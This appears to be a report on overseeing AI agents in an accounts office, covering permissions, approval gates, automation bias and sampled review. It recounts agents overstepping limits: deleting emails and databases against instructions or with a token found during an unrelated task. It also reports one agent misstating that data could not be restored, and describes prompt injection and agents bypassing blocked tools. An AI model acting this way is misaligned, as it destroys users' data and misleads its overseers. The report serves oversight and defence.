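More capable models may not reduce the value of stating requirements. When Ma and colleagues repeated their scoring with o3-mini, a more capable model than GPT-4o, the ROPE group's gain grew from 19 to 23 points, while the control group's grew only from 1 to 2. The better model produced better results from complete instructions but could not fill in missing requirements. Both models are old now, but a newer one still could not take account of a price agreed by telephone unless someone gave it that information.

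The results from Li and colleagues show that better writing can prevent only some of an agent's failures. When a simulated user's request led to a lower score than the original wording, the main cause in 60% of cases was that the agent acted on what the user asked for but still got something wrong. Requirements that the user never mentioned were the main cause in 17%. Even a perfect writing course would not have prevented the failures in the 60% group. Better models might, but until then the clerk needs other protection against an agent that mishandles a clear instruction.

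She also has to recognise a wrong draft, whoever wrote it, and AI may be little help with this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) found evidence of a negative effect when computer engineering students used a language model to inspect requirements for defects. Ellis and Huang's participants also had trouble judging their agents. When they had to choose between the agent that used their instructions and the one that used their choices, they picked the more accurate one 56% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

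If the clerk uses AI to draft her specification, she could write the five test cases, with the results she expects, before she reads the draft. She would then compare the agent's work with a judgement she formed before a fluent draft could influence it. None of these experiments tested that order, but it would take her perhaps twenty minutes.

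## Setting permissions and approval gates

The clerk's corrected instruction tells the agent never to change the bank details in a supplier's record. If the agent's user account has permission to edit those records, that instruction is the only safeguard. If IT removes the permission, the accounting software blocks every edit the agent attempts, even when the model has misread the instruction, lost it or followed a fraudster's email instead.

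The software around the model enforces permissions and approval gates, so they apply whatever the model requests. The clerk still needs a specification, because she can't express "find the order number wherever it appears" as a permission setting. But for the few things the agent must never do, she needs to know what would stop it if it ignored her instructions.

Agents sometimes fail to follow instructions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 56 of the reports, unfollowed instructions contributed to the problem. The model ignored an instruction in 38 of these, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from. Some reports involved both.

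Instructions can get lost because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session gets too long, the software condenses the earlier part (engineers call this compaction), and the shorter version may omit an instruction. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't fix this, because the instruction is no longer in the text the model receives.

### Three agents that deleted data

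In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it started deleting emails without waiting for her approval. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue ordered it to stop, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

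TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them and attributes the failure to compaction. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her trial was probably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results could not have revealed the problem.

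Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had a similar experience in July 2025. He was building an app with Replit's agent by describing what he wanted in plain language. SaaStr writes that on the ninth day the agent deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he restored it himself.

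A twelfth warning would not have helped, because the platform could not enforce a freeze and the app used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr's team had never suspected. Replit responded by automatically separating test and live databases and developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

In the third case, from April 2026, nobody had even mentioned deletion to the agent. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. During an unrelated task, the agent found a token, a long password that lets one program use another, on the user's computer. It used the token to delete the company's live database at Railway, its cloud provider. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the deletion took nine seconds, and the last available backup was three months old.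 Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data.

PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a post on X that his company had created the token only to add and remove web addresses, and that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete live data. Railway largely agrees. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the company explains that it offered narrower tokens, but that its set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by token took effect immediately until Railway added the same delay after the incident.

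| Case | Who was using the agent | What a trained novice could have changed | What she could not have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A director of AI alignment research | Withhold permission to delete, if the email service allows it; find out how to stop the agent before starting it | How the software condenses long sessions |
| Replit | A software entrepreneur working without a developer | Ask whether the agent can reach live data; keep the real records out until the app is finished | The platform's single database |
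| PocketOS | A software start-up | Ask which tokens the agent can find and what each one allows; keep a recent backup elsewhere | Railway's unclear choice of tokens and its immediate deletion |

None of these people was a typical non-technical employee, though Lemkin came closest. Fortune calls him a software engineer, but SaaStr says his team built its apps without a developer. Technical knowledge did not prevent the deletions, and the questions in the table require little of it, although a novice might have to ask IT for the answers. SaaStr now advises non-technical founders to learn the disciplines around coding rather than coding itself.

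The accounts come mostly from the people and companies involved, and they became news because they were dramatic. They show how such failures happen but not how often, and nobody has tested whether a course would have prevented them.

### Working out the agent's permissions

The clerk should first list everything the agent's tools and user account allow, including actions she doesn't want it to take. Zhong and colleagues note that coding agents run with all the privileges of the person using them. If the clerk's agent used her login, it could do whatever she can, including deleting email and editing supplier records. A separate account for the agent, like the one Microsoft's invoice agent has, makes the list much shorter.

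Next, she sorts the actions by how easily she could undo them and how much harm they could do. She should test the undo function herself, because Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data. She should also ask whether it works for the agent's actions. PocketOS would have had 48 hours to cancel a deletion made on Railway's website, but it had no time to cancel the one the agent made with a token.

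She can then apply what security specialists usually call least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. If the agent never needs an action, she asks IT to remove the permission rather than add a gate, because a tired person could still approve the action at a gate. Gates are for serious actions that the agent must sometimes take.

| Action | If it goes wrong | Setting |
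|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery notes | Nothing changes, but private data could leak if the agent can also send it | Allow, for the accounts mailbox only |
| Record an invoice and match it to an order | The clerk can correct it before payment | Allow |
| Draft an email to a supplier | The clerk can delete the draft | Allow |
| Send or forward an email | Nobody can reliably recall it | No access; the clerk sends |
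| Delete an email | The firm may lose evidence of what a supplier agreed | No access |
| Edit a purchase order | A changed price could hide an overcharge | No access |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Payments could go to a fraudster | No access; the clerk edits them after a telephone call |
| Prepare a routine payment | The manager can remove it before release | Allow |
| Prepare a large payment, or the first to a new supplier or new bank account | The firm may not get the money back after release | Gate; the clerk approves |
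| Release a payment | Often irreversible | No access; the manager releases |

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Krebs on Security describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. The clerk's agent has to read both the firm's accounts and email from strangers, so the obvious permission to remove is the one to send information out.

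A block also has to cover every way of doing the same thing. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, an agent could get around a restriction on its file tools by typing a command instead. Some agents could not delete a file with the tool provided but could use the computer's ordinary delete command. Similarly, an office agent might be unable to edit a supplier record but able to import a spreadsheet that overwrites it. The clerk is unlikely to think of this, so she should ask IT whether the agent has other ways to make the change. She can also tell the agent, in a test copy of the system, to change a supplier's bank details. The change should fail because the software blocks it, not just because the model doesn't attempt it.

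Finally, the clerk writes down who can stop the agent, how they do it and who takes over when that person is away. Yue wanted to stop her agent but didn't know that she couldn't do it from her phone. If only an administrator can switch the agent off, as with Microsoft's product, the clerk needs that person's phone number, and the two should rehearse a shutdown before launch.

### The arithmetic of approvals

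Requiring approval for every action can take up much of the time an agent would save. Suppose the agent takes five actions for each invoice: it opens the attachment, records the details, finds the order, marks the match and prepares the payment. For 400 invoices a month, the clerk would have to approve 2,000 actions, which would take 16.7 hours at 30 seconds each. Processing the invoices by hand took 40 hours, at six minutes each, so approvals alone would take more than 40% of that time.

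She could instead require approval only for large payments, new suppliers and changed bank details. If last month's invoices included 45 payments over £5,000, ten first payments to new suppliers and five to changed bank accounts, she would have 60 payments to approve. At three minutes each, they would take three hours.

| | Gate every action | Gate the serious ones |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals a month | 2,000 | 60 |
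| Approvals a working day (20 a month) | 100 | 3 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Total time a month | 16.7 hours | 3 hours |

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption of three minutes per approval. Even at ten minutes each, 60 approvals would take ten hours, and she would still have twenty times as long for each decision as if everything needed her approval. The three-hour total excludes phone calls to confirm bank details, the emails she sends herself, and the time she spends checking finished work.

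Fewer gates can also make errors a larger share of the requests the clerk reviews. If six of the 2,000 actions in a month were wrong and she had to review them all, one request in 333 would be bad. If she reviewed only the 60 gated payments and four of the six errors were among them, one in 15 would be bad, which should make it easier to stay alert. But the other two errors would go through without her approval. One might be a duplicate £300 invoice, which only the manager or a later check could catch. A fraudster who guessed the approval limit could also bill the firm £4,900 to stay under it.

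She can choose the limit by sorting last month's invoices by amount and counting how many would need approval at each possible limit. If there are more than she can read properly, she should raise the limit or ask for help with the approvals. Otherwise she will probably approve requests without reading them.

### When people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the habit of agreeing to requests without reading them because there are too many. The best descriptions of it come from people who work in software. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about handling requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One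 interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People probably overstate their own care in a survey, so the real situation may be worse. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. A researcher would have to know how many of the bad requests people approved to distinguish fatigue from justified approval.

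About 77% of the practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. They also cared about whether they could undo an action. This supports setting approval gates by how serious a request is, since people already try to save their attention for serious requests but have to pick them out from all the others.

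Some people stop using approvals entirely. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file problems that Zhong and colleagues examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't tell the user enough to make a sensible decision (some reports fall into both groups). A typical request showed a line of computer code without saying which files it would change.

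A course on reading approval requests carefully wouldn't help employees who have switched the requests off, and would do little for those who receive unreadable ones. Weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, more than twice as many as user review did. These figures come from public complaints and security reports about coding agents, so they can't be used to estimate how often approvals fail, especially in an accounts office.

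### What an approval request should show

Better approval requests seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the clerk's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor the summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

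Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
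| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the difference could be due to chance. People also rejected slightly more legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed.

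Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The session lasted only about 20 minutes, and every second request was unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, as they would be for the clerk. They don't report the volunteers' occupations, so the results may not apply to finance staff.

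The clerk probably can't redesign the software's approval screen, but she can ask what it will show before the firm buys the software. A prompt that reads "Approve payment 4471?" gives her almost nothing to check. A useful approval request would show the supplier, the amounts on the invoice and the order, the date the bank details last changed, and her rule about new accounts. Hossain and colleagues recommend taking these facts from the software's records rather than from the agent's description of what it did, which may be wrong.

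### What non-technical people choose

In the approval study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

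One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model passed on, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action and 54% in the group with the AI filter. The gap with the group that reviewed every action is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap with the AI filter group is less certain.

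Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, which accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan could not establish why these participants approved actions more often than the other groups did. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them, but the experiment did not test this. All three groups reported feeling in control.

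The result counts against recommending fewer gates, because the people who had to approve every action blocked the most. But they had only 18 actions to judge, and the clerk would have 100 a day. Yan's experiment was too short to show the effects of fatigue over several months. The stakes were also imaginary. Unrequested actions aren't always harmful, and some participants may simply have liked the idea of a lounge pass.

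Trainers can use the finding that choosing "ask" feels cautious but leaves the same employee to decide later, when they are busier. An exercise could give employees ten possible agent actions and let them choose "ask" for only three. For the rest, they would have to decide whether to always allow the action or forbid it. Neither Yan nor the other researchers tested this kind of training.

### Who should set the gates

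The clerk and IT staff can each prevent mistakes that the other would make. The clerk knows which suppliers often change banks, what an unusual amount looks like and how many interruptions she can handle. IT staff know which tokens exist and whether the agent can get round a blocked tool.

Yan's experiment gives a reason not to let employees set every permission themselves. Both of the assistant's attempts to read private information were unnecessary, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Only ten of 35 participants chose that rule, and those who chose "ask" approved 70% of the attempts. A central team could have set the "never" rule for everyone, although Yan did not test rules set by an employer. The participants also had to write their rules without knowing what the assistant would do, whereas the clerk has a year of invoices to consult.

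Time pressure is another reason. One of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. If the clerk can remove a gate by herself, she is most likely to do it on the last Thursday of the month, when the queue is longest and mistakes are easiest to miss.

But central teams can be too strict. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off its deletion protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. If head office made the clerk approve every draft email, she might ask for an exemption that covered far more than drafts.

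IT and the finance manager can sensibly set the outer limits, such as barring the agent from seeing bank details or releasing payments, and let the clerk set the approval gates within them. She could add a gate or lower a payment limit whenever she liked, but would need the manager's agreement to loosen anything. Some products already support part of this. Abdelwahab describes a Railway setting that lets administrators disable certain actions for everyone else in a team.

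In a firm with no product team, the administrator who connects the mailbox may be the only person available to help. The administrator would need no more than an hour with the clerk's table of actions to compare each setting with what the agent's account can actually do. They should repeat the comparison whenever the agent gets a new tool, because a gate on payments does not cover a payment method added later.

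## Reviewing the agent's work

Approval gates cover only 60 serious payments a month, so most of the 400 invoices reach the manager without the clerk's approval. The clerk can find out whether the agent handled them correctly only by checking the finished work. Many organisations depend on this kind of check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

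### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The clerk would make this error if the agent missed a duplicate invoice and she didn't look for it because the daily report listed nothing. In a commission error, a person follows wrong output, as the clerk would if she accepted the agent's report that 120 chairs had arrived when the delivery note showed 100.

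Researchers have studied these mistakes for decades, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of that research, found automation bias in both novices and experts. It traced much of the problem to attention, since people monitor a machine worst when other tasks compete for their time, as they do all day for the clerk.

Reviewers can also have sensible reasons to check less. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Most adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI.

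Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a mathematical model of this choice. Checking works like a search, in which each extra minute improves the chance of finding an error but adds less than the minute before. Checking pays only if the AI's error rate is above a threshold:

threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it now)

If it takes five minutes to check for an error, ten minutes to fix one and 600 minutes to sort out one that was missed, checking saves time only when the agent's error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. On this model, it makes sense to check less as the agent improves, and to stop when its error rate falls below that threshold.

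Problems arise when the reviewer overestimates the agent's reliability. In Lijo's example, a person who underestimates a high error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of work on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, because more errors get through. These figures are theoretical, and Lijo tested the idea only on AI reviewers, not people.

The clerk is likely to underestimate the error rate because she can count only the errors she notices. If the agent gets 2% of 400 invoices wrong each month, it makes eight mistakes. If she catches four in ten, she sees about three and concludes that the agent is right more than 99% of the time. The errors she misses make the agent look more reliable, which gives her a reason to check less.

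The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". A screen that shows the clerk each invoice beside its order may therefore help more than a reminder to concentrate.

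Automation bias may be weaker in people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks that resembled their own jobs, whereas many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the result. The clerk knows invoices and will have to deal with the angry supplier, so she has more reason to check the agent's work.

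### Checks that can reveal an error

A check can reveal an agent's mistake only if its result would have been different without the mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and sometimes had a defect that the tests did not catch.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were still highly confident in their work. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. The participants could program, so a technical background did not prevent these mistakes.

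The clerk's generic check might be that the invoice is in the right folder and the total looks normal. The table lists some better checks.

| What the agent reports | A check that would pass anyway | A check that could reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity matches | The invoice says 120 chairs | The delivery note says 120 chairs |
| There is no duplicate | The invoice number is new | No other payment to this supplier has the same order number and amount |
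| The bank details are correct | The payment and the invoice show the same account | The account is the one the firm used last time |
| There is nothing to report | The daily report arrived at 4 pm | Every invoice in the mailbox appears in the agent's records |

The last row is the easiest to forget, because an invoice that the agent skipped leaves nothing to review.

A better display of an agent's work does not guarantee better checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they read the usual log of the agent's steps. A new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

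### Calling the agent an employee

The name a firm gives its agent might also affect how carefully people check its work. In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues invited the 1,261 HR and finance managers they had surveyed to take part in an experiment, and analysed the results of 813. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Each had 20 minutes to check five documents, in which the researchers had deliberately placed errors.

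The managers in each field saw the same documents, but the researchers varied what they said about the author. Some read that they themselves had used an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had been on their team for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest read that a human employee called Alex had written them.

Across all managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Those who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught 41% of the errors on average, and those who thought they were checking a person's work did about equally well, so automation bias can't explain most of the missed errors. Experienced managers missed more than half of the errors in familiar kinds of document when they had little time.

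The label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. The table shows the average for those who read about an AI tool and the estimated result under the "AI employee" label.

| Managers with agents on their firm's chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a further review | 50% | 72% |
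| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The review score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. It fell by 7 percentage points, or about 16%, and requests for further review rose by 22 points, or 44%.

The extra requests were not necessarily a bad sign. The researchers rewarded managers who asked for help after catching fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who asked after catching more. Under the "AI employee" label, managers' requests matched their actual results more closely. In an office, though, a second reviewer takes time and may assume the first has checked the work properly.

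### How far to trust the subgroup result

About 190 of the 813 managers worked in organisations with agents on their charts, or roughly 60 for each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the comparison within this group is fair, but the group is small. If the label affected both kinds of organisation equally, a gap as large as the one in review scores would still appear by chance about one time in 30. For review requests, the chance is about one in 250, so that result is firmer.

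Researchers who divide their participants in enough ways will eventually find a striking difference by chance. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by daily use of AI, industry and company size, which they take as evidence that the organisation chart itself matters. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers predicted this result.

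Organisations also chose whether to put agents on their charts. Those that did tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and they may differ in other ways that nobody measured. The experiment therefore can't show that adding an agent to a chart makes managers more sensitive to the label.

Public accounts have described the result less carefully. Fortune (2026) reported that the practice is making human employees worse at their jobs. In their own summary for the BCG Henderson Institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that humanising AI can reduce review quality, but leave out that the average effect was close to zero. The result is a good reason to run another experiment and to avoid the label where it brings no benefit.

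### Managing an agent without promoting it

Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, seems to advise the opposite. He recommends managing an agent much like an employee, by giving it a set role and limits, deciding who is accountable for its work, and assessing it regularly. He also wants people to remain responsible for oversight and risk.

These are mostly good management practices, but the experiment did not test them. It changed only the description of the author. Wiles and colleagues themselves recommend that every agent have a named human owner and that firms set minimum standards for review. Fuller could easily accept both recommendations.

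They differ more on presentation. Fuller expects his approach to improve adoption, but the "AI employee" label did not make managers in the experiment keener to adopt AI. The label may also make it easier to blame the software. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that one organisation named its agent Kevin, and that people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong. The agent can't be penalised, and the question draws attention away from whoever approved the work.

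The clerk's firm can follow Fuller's advice without giving the agent a name or a place on the chart. The agent needs a written scope, a monthly check of its results and an owner. If the agent pays a supplier twice, the firm's record should show what the agent did and who was responsible for checking the payment.

### Three trials with trained doctors

Some of the best evidence on whether training protects reviewers comes from medicine. In three randomised trials from Lahore, physicians who had all received training in AI diagnosed written cases, and graders marked their reasoning against an expert rubric. The AI gave advice but took no actions.

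| Physicians | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Correct AI advice, or advice with errors in three of six cases | 84.9% with correct advice, 73.3% with errors |
| 72 | Advice with errors in three of six cases, with or without accuracy cues on screen | 7.6 points higher with the cues |
| 60, of whom 58 finished | Access to AI, or ordinary resources only | 71.4% with AI, 42.6% without |

The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the faulty advice lowered scores by 14 points after statistical adjustment. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

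This shows that 20 hours of training were not enough, though they may still have helped. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would have had to give the same faulty advice to physicians who had not taken the course. The course would look valuable if those physicians had scored 60%, but not if they had scored 73%, as the trained physicians did.

The trial may also overstate how much the errors misled physicians, because the group shown errors got correct advice on only three of the six cases, while the other group got it on all six. Even a physician who recognised and ignored every error would have had less help. A third group given no advice on the three cases with errors would have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

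In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial with 72 physicians, some of them saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. They also saw a score and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice, based on the average rating from three language models. The likely benefit ranges from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so it could be small. It's unclear from the trial which cue helped, because both were tested together.

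The coloured light reminded physicians to pay attention and also suggested which advice might be wrong. An invoice system could similarly have a second model rate each match, so the clerk could start with the doubtful ones. But she might come to trust the green lights as she once trusted the agent, and the trial was too short to show whether that happens.

The trial with 60 physicians suggests that people can be too suspicious of an AI's work. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with AI did far better than those without it and took about as long. The model was GPT-4o, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial. On its own, the model scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so some of them probably rejected or failed to use good advice.

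People in medicine also have difficulty reviewing AI output. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students did not seem able to reliably tell helpful AI influence from harmful influence. Employees have to learn which outputs to doubt, because a course that only makes them more sceptical could lead them to reject more correct outputs even as they accept fewer wrong ones.

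### Practising with a machine that fails

Courses usually tell people that AI can make mistakes. Two older experiments in Berlin tested whether letting people experience some of those mistakes works better. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of an automated aid that detected faults and suggested their causes. The students could check everything the aid reported.

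In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 23 students whose results they used that the diagnostic aid might fail. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice. The aid then missed another fault in the main session. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid missed a second fault in that session, the gap almost disappeared, presumably because everyone had now seen a failure.

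But the practice did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which wrong diagnoses during practice made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch for missed faults.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 students. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, the aid gave all the students a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 who had seen the early failure accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

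Whether the aid had first been right five times or twenty times made no significant difference. Students trusted it more with each success, but they did not check noticeably less as the session went on. This goes somewhat against the idea that a long run of correct outputs makes people careless. However, the session lasted two hours at most, whereas the clerk will work with her agent for months, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several other studies in which people monitored highly reliable systems less well.

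Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of the five seemed not to have taken it in, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A record that the clerk opened the delivery note is therefore weak evidence that she compared the quantities. She could instead type in the delivered quantity before the screen shows her the agent's figure.

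A trainer could use these results to build a batch of practice invoices in which the agent wrongly reports some matches and skips some invoices entirely. The batch would include both kinds of failure because practice with one may not help with the other. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and neither experiment contradicts that, since some students still made mistakes after practice. But the experiments do show that practice can reduce the bias, at least among students tested on the same day. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts for months in an accounts office.

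### How many invoices to check

The clerk can't check everything closely, but she can check a random sample. Suppose the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong. The chance that any one invoice is correct is 0.98, and the chance that *n* invoices are all correct is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one error, she needs that number to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.02) = 148.3, so she checks 149 invoices.

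Lijo gives a shortcut, which is to divide three by the error rate. Here, 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150.

The formula assumes that she recognises every error in her sample. If she catches only some, she has to multiply the error rate by the share she catches. If she catches 44%, the formula uses 0.0088 instead of 0.02, and she needs to check 339 invoices. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught 41%, and at that rate she would need to check 364.

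| Agent's error rate | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 145 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 364 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 730 |

At two minutes each, 364 checks take about 12 hours a month and cover almost every invoice. If the clerk spent three minutes on each check and caught 80% of the errors, she would need only 186 checks, or a little over nine hours, so slower and better checks can save time. She may already do better than the managers did, since comparing an invoice with an order is easier than finding an unspecified mistake in a budget.

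The sample has to be random. If she picks the invoices at the top of the queue, she may get only the suppliers who bill early in the month. She can use a spreadsheet to give each invoice a random number, sort the list by that number, and take her sample from the top. She should also check all the risky invoices, such as those from new suppliers, but keep their results separate so that they don't distort her estimate of the error rate.

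If she checks 149 invoices carefully and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 2%. The agent could still get seven invoices wrong a month, and a £3 mistake counts the same as a £30,000 one in this calculation. If she does find an error, she should look for others of the same kind. For example, if the agent missed a duplicate, she should search the whole month for duplicates and reread the rule about them in her specification.

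She can combine clean samples from several months to get a firmer estimate and then check less. But the old results may no longer apply after the supplier changes the model, someone edits the specification, or a new kind of invoice arrives.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Good sampling does not help if the clerk can no longer recognise a wrong invoice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people need practice at a task to oversee it well, and that using an AI system takes that practice away. A better agent could therefore weaken oversight.

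The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that may become cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% of the time after it.

The study was observational and included only 19 doctors. The patients in the before and after periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. Loss of skill may explain the result, but the study can't establish that it does.

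There is more evidence that AI can stop beginners from acquiring a skill. *Brainrot* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers, in which those given AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding its faults. In the puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help did worse once the AI was no longer available. But weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

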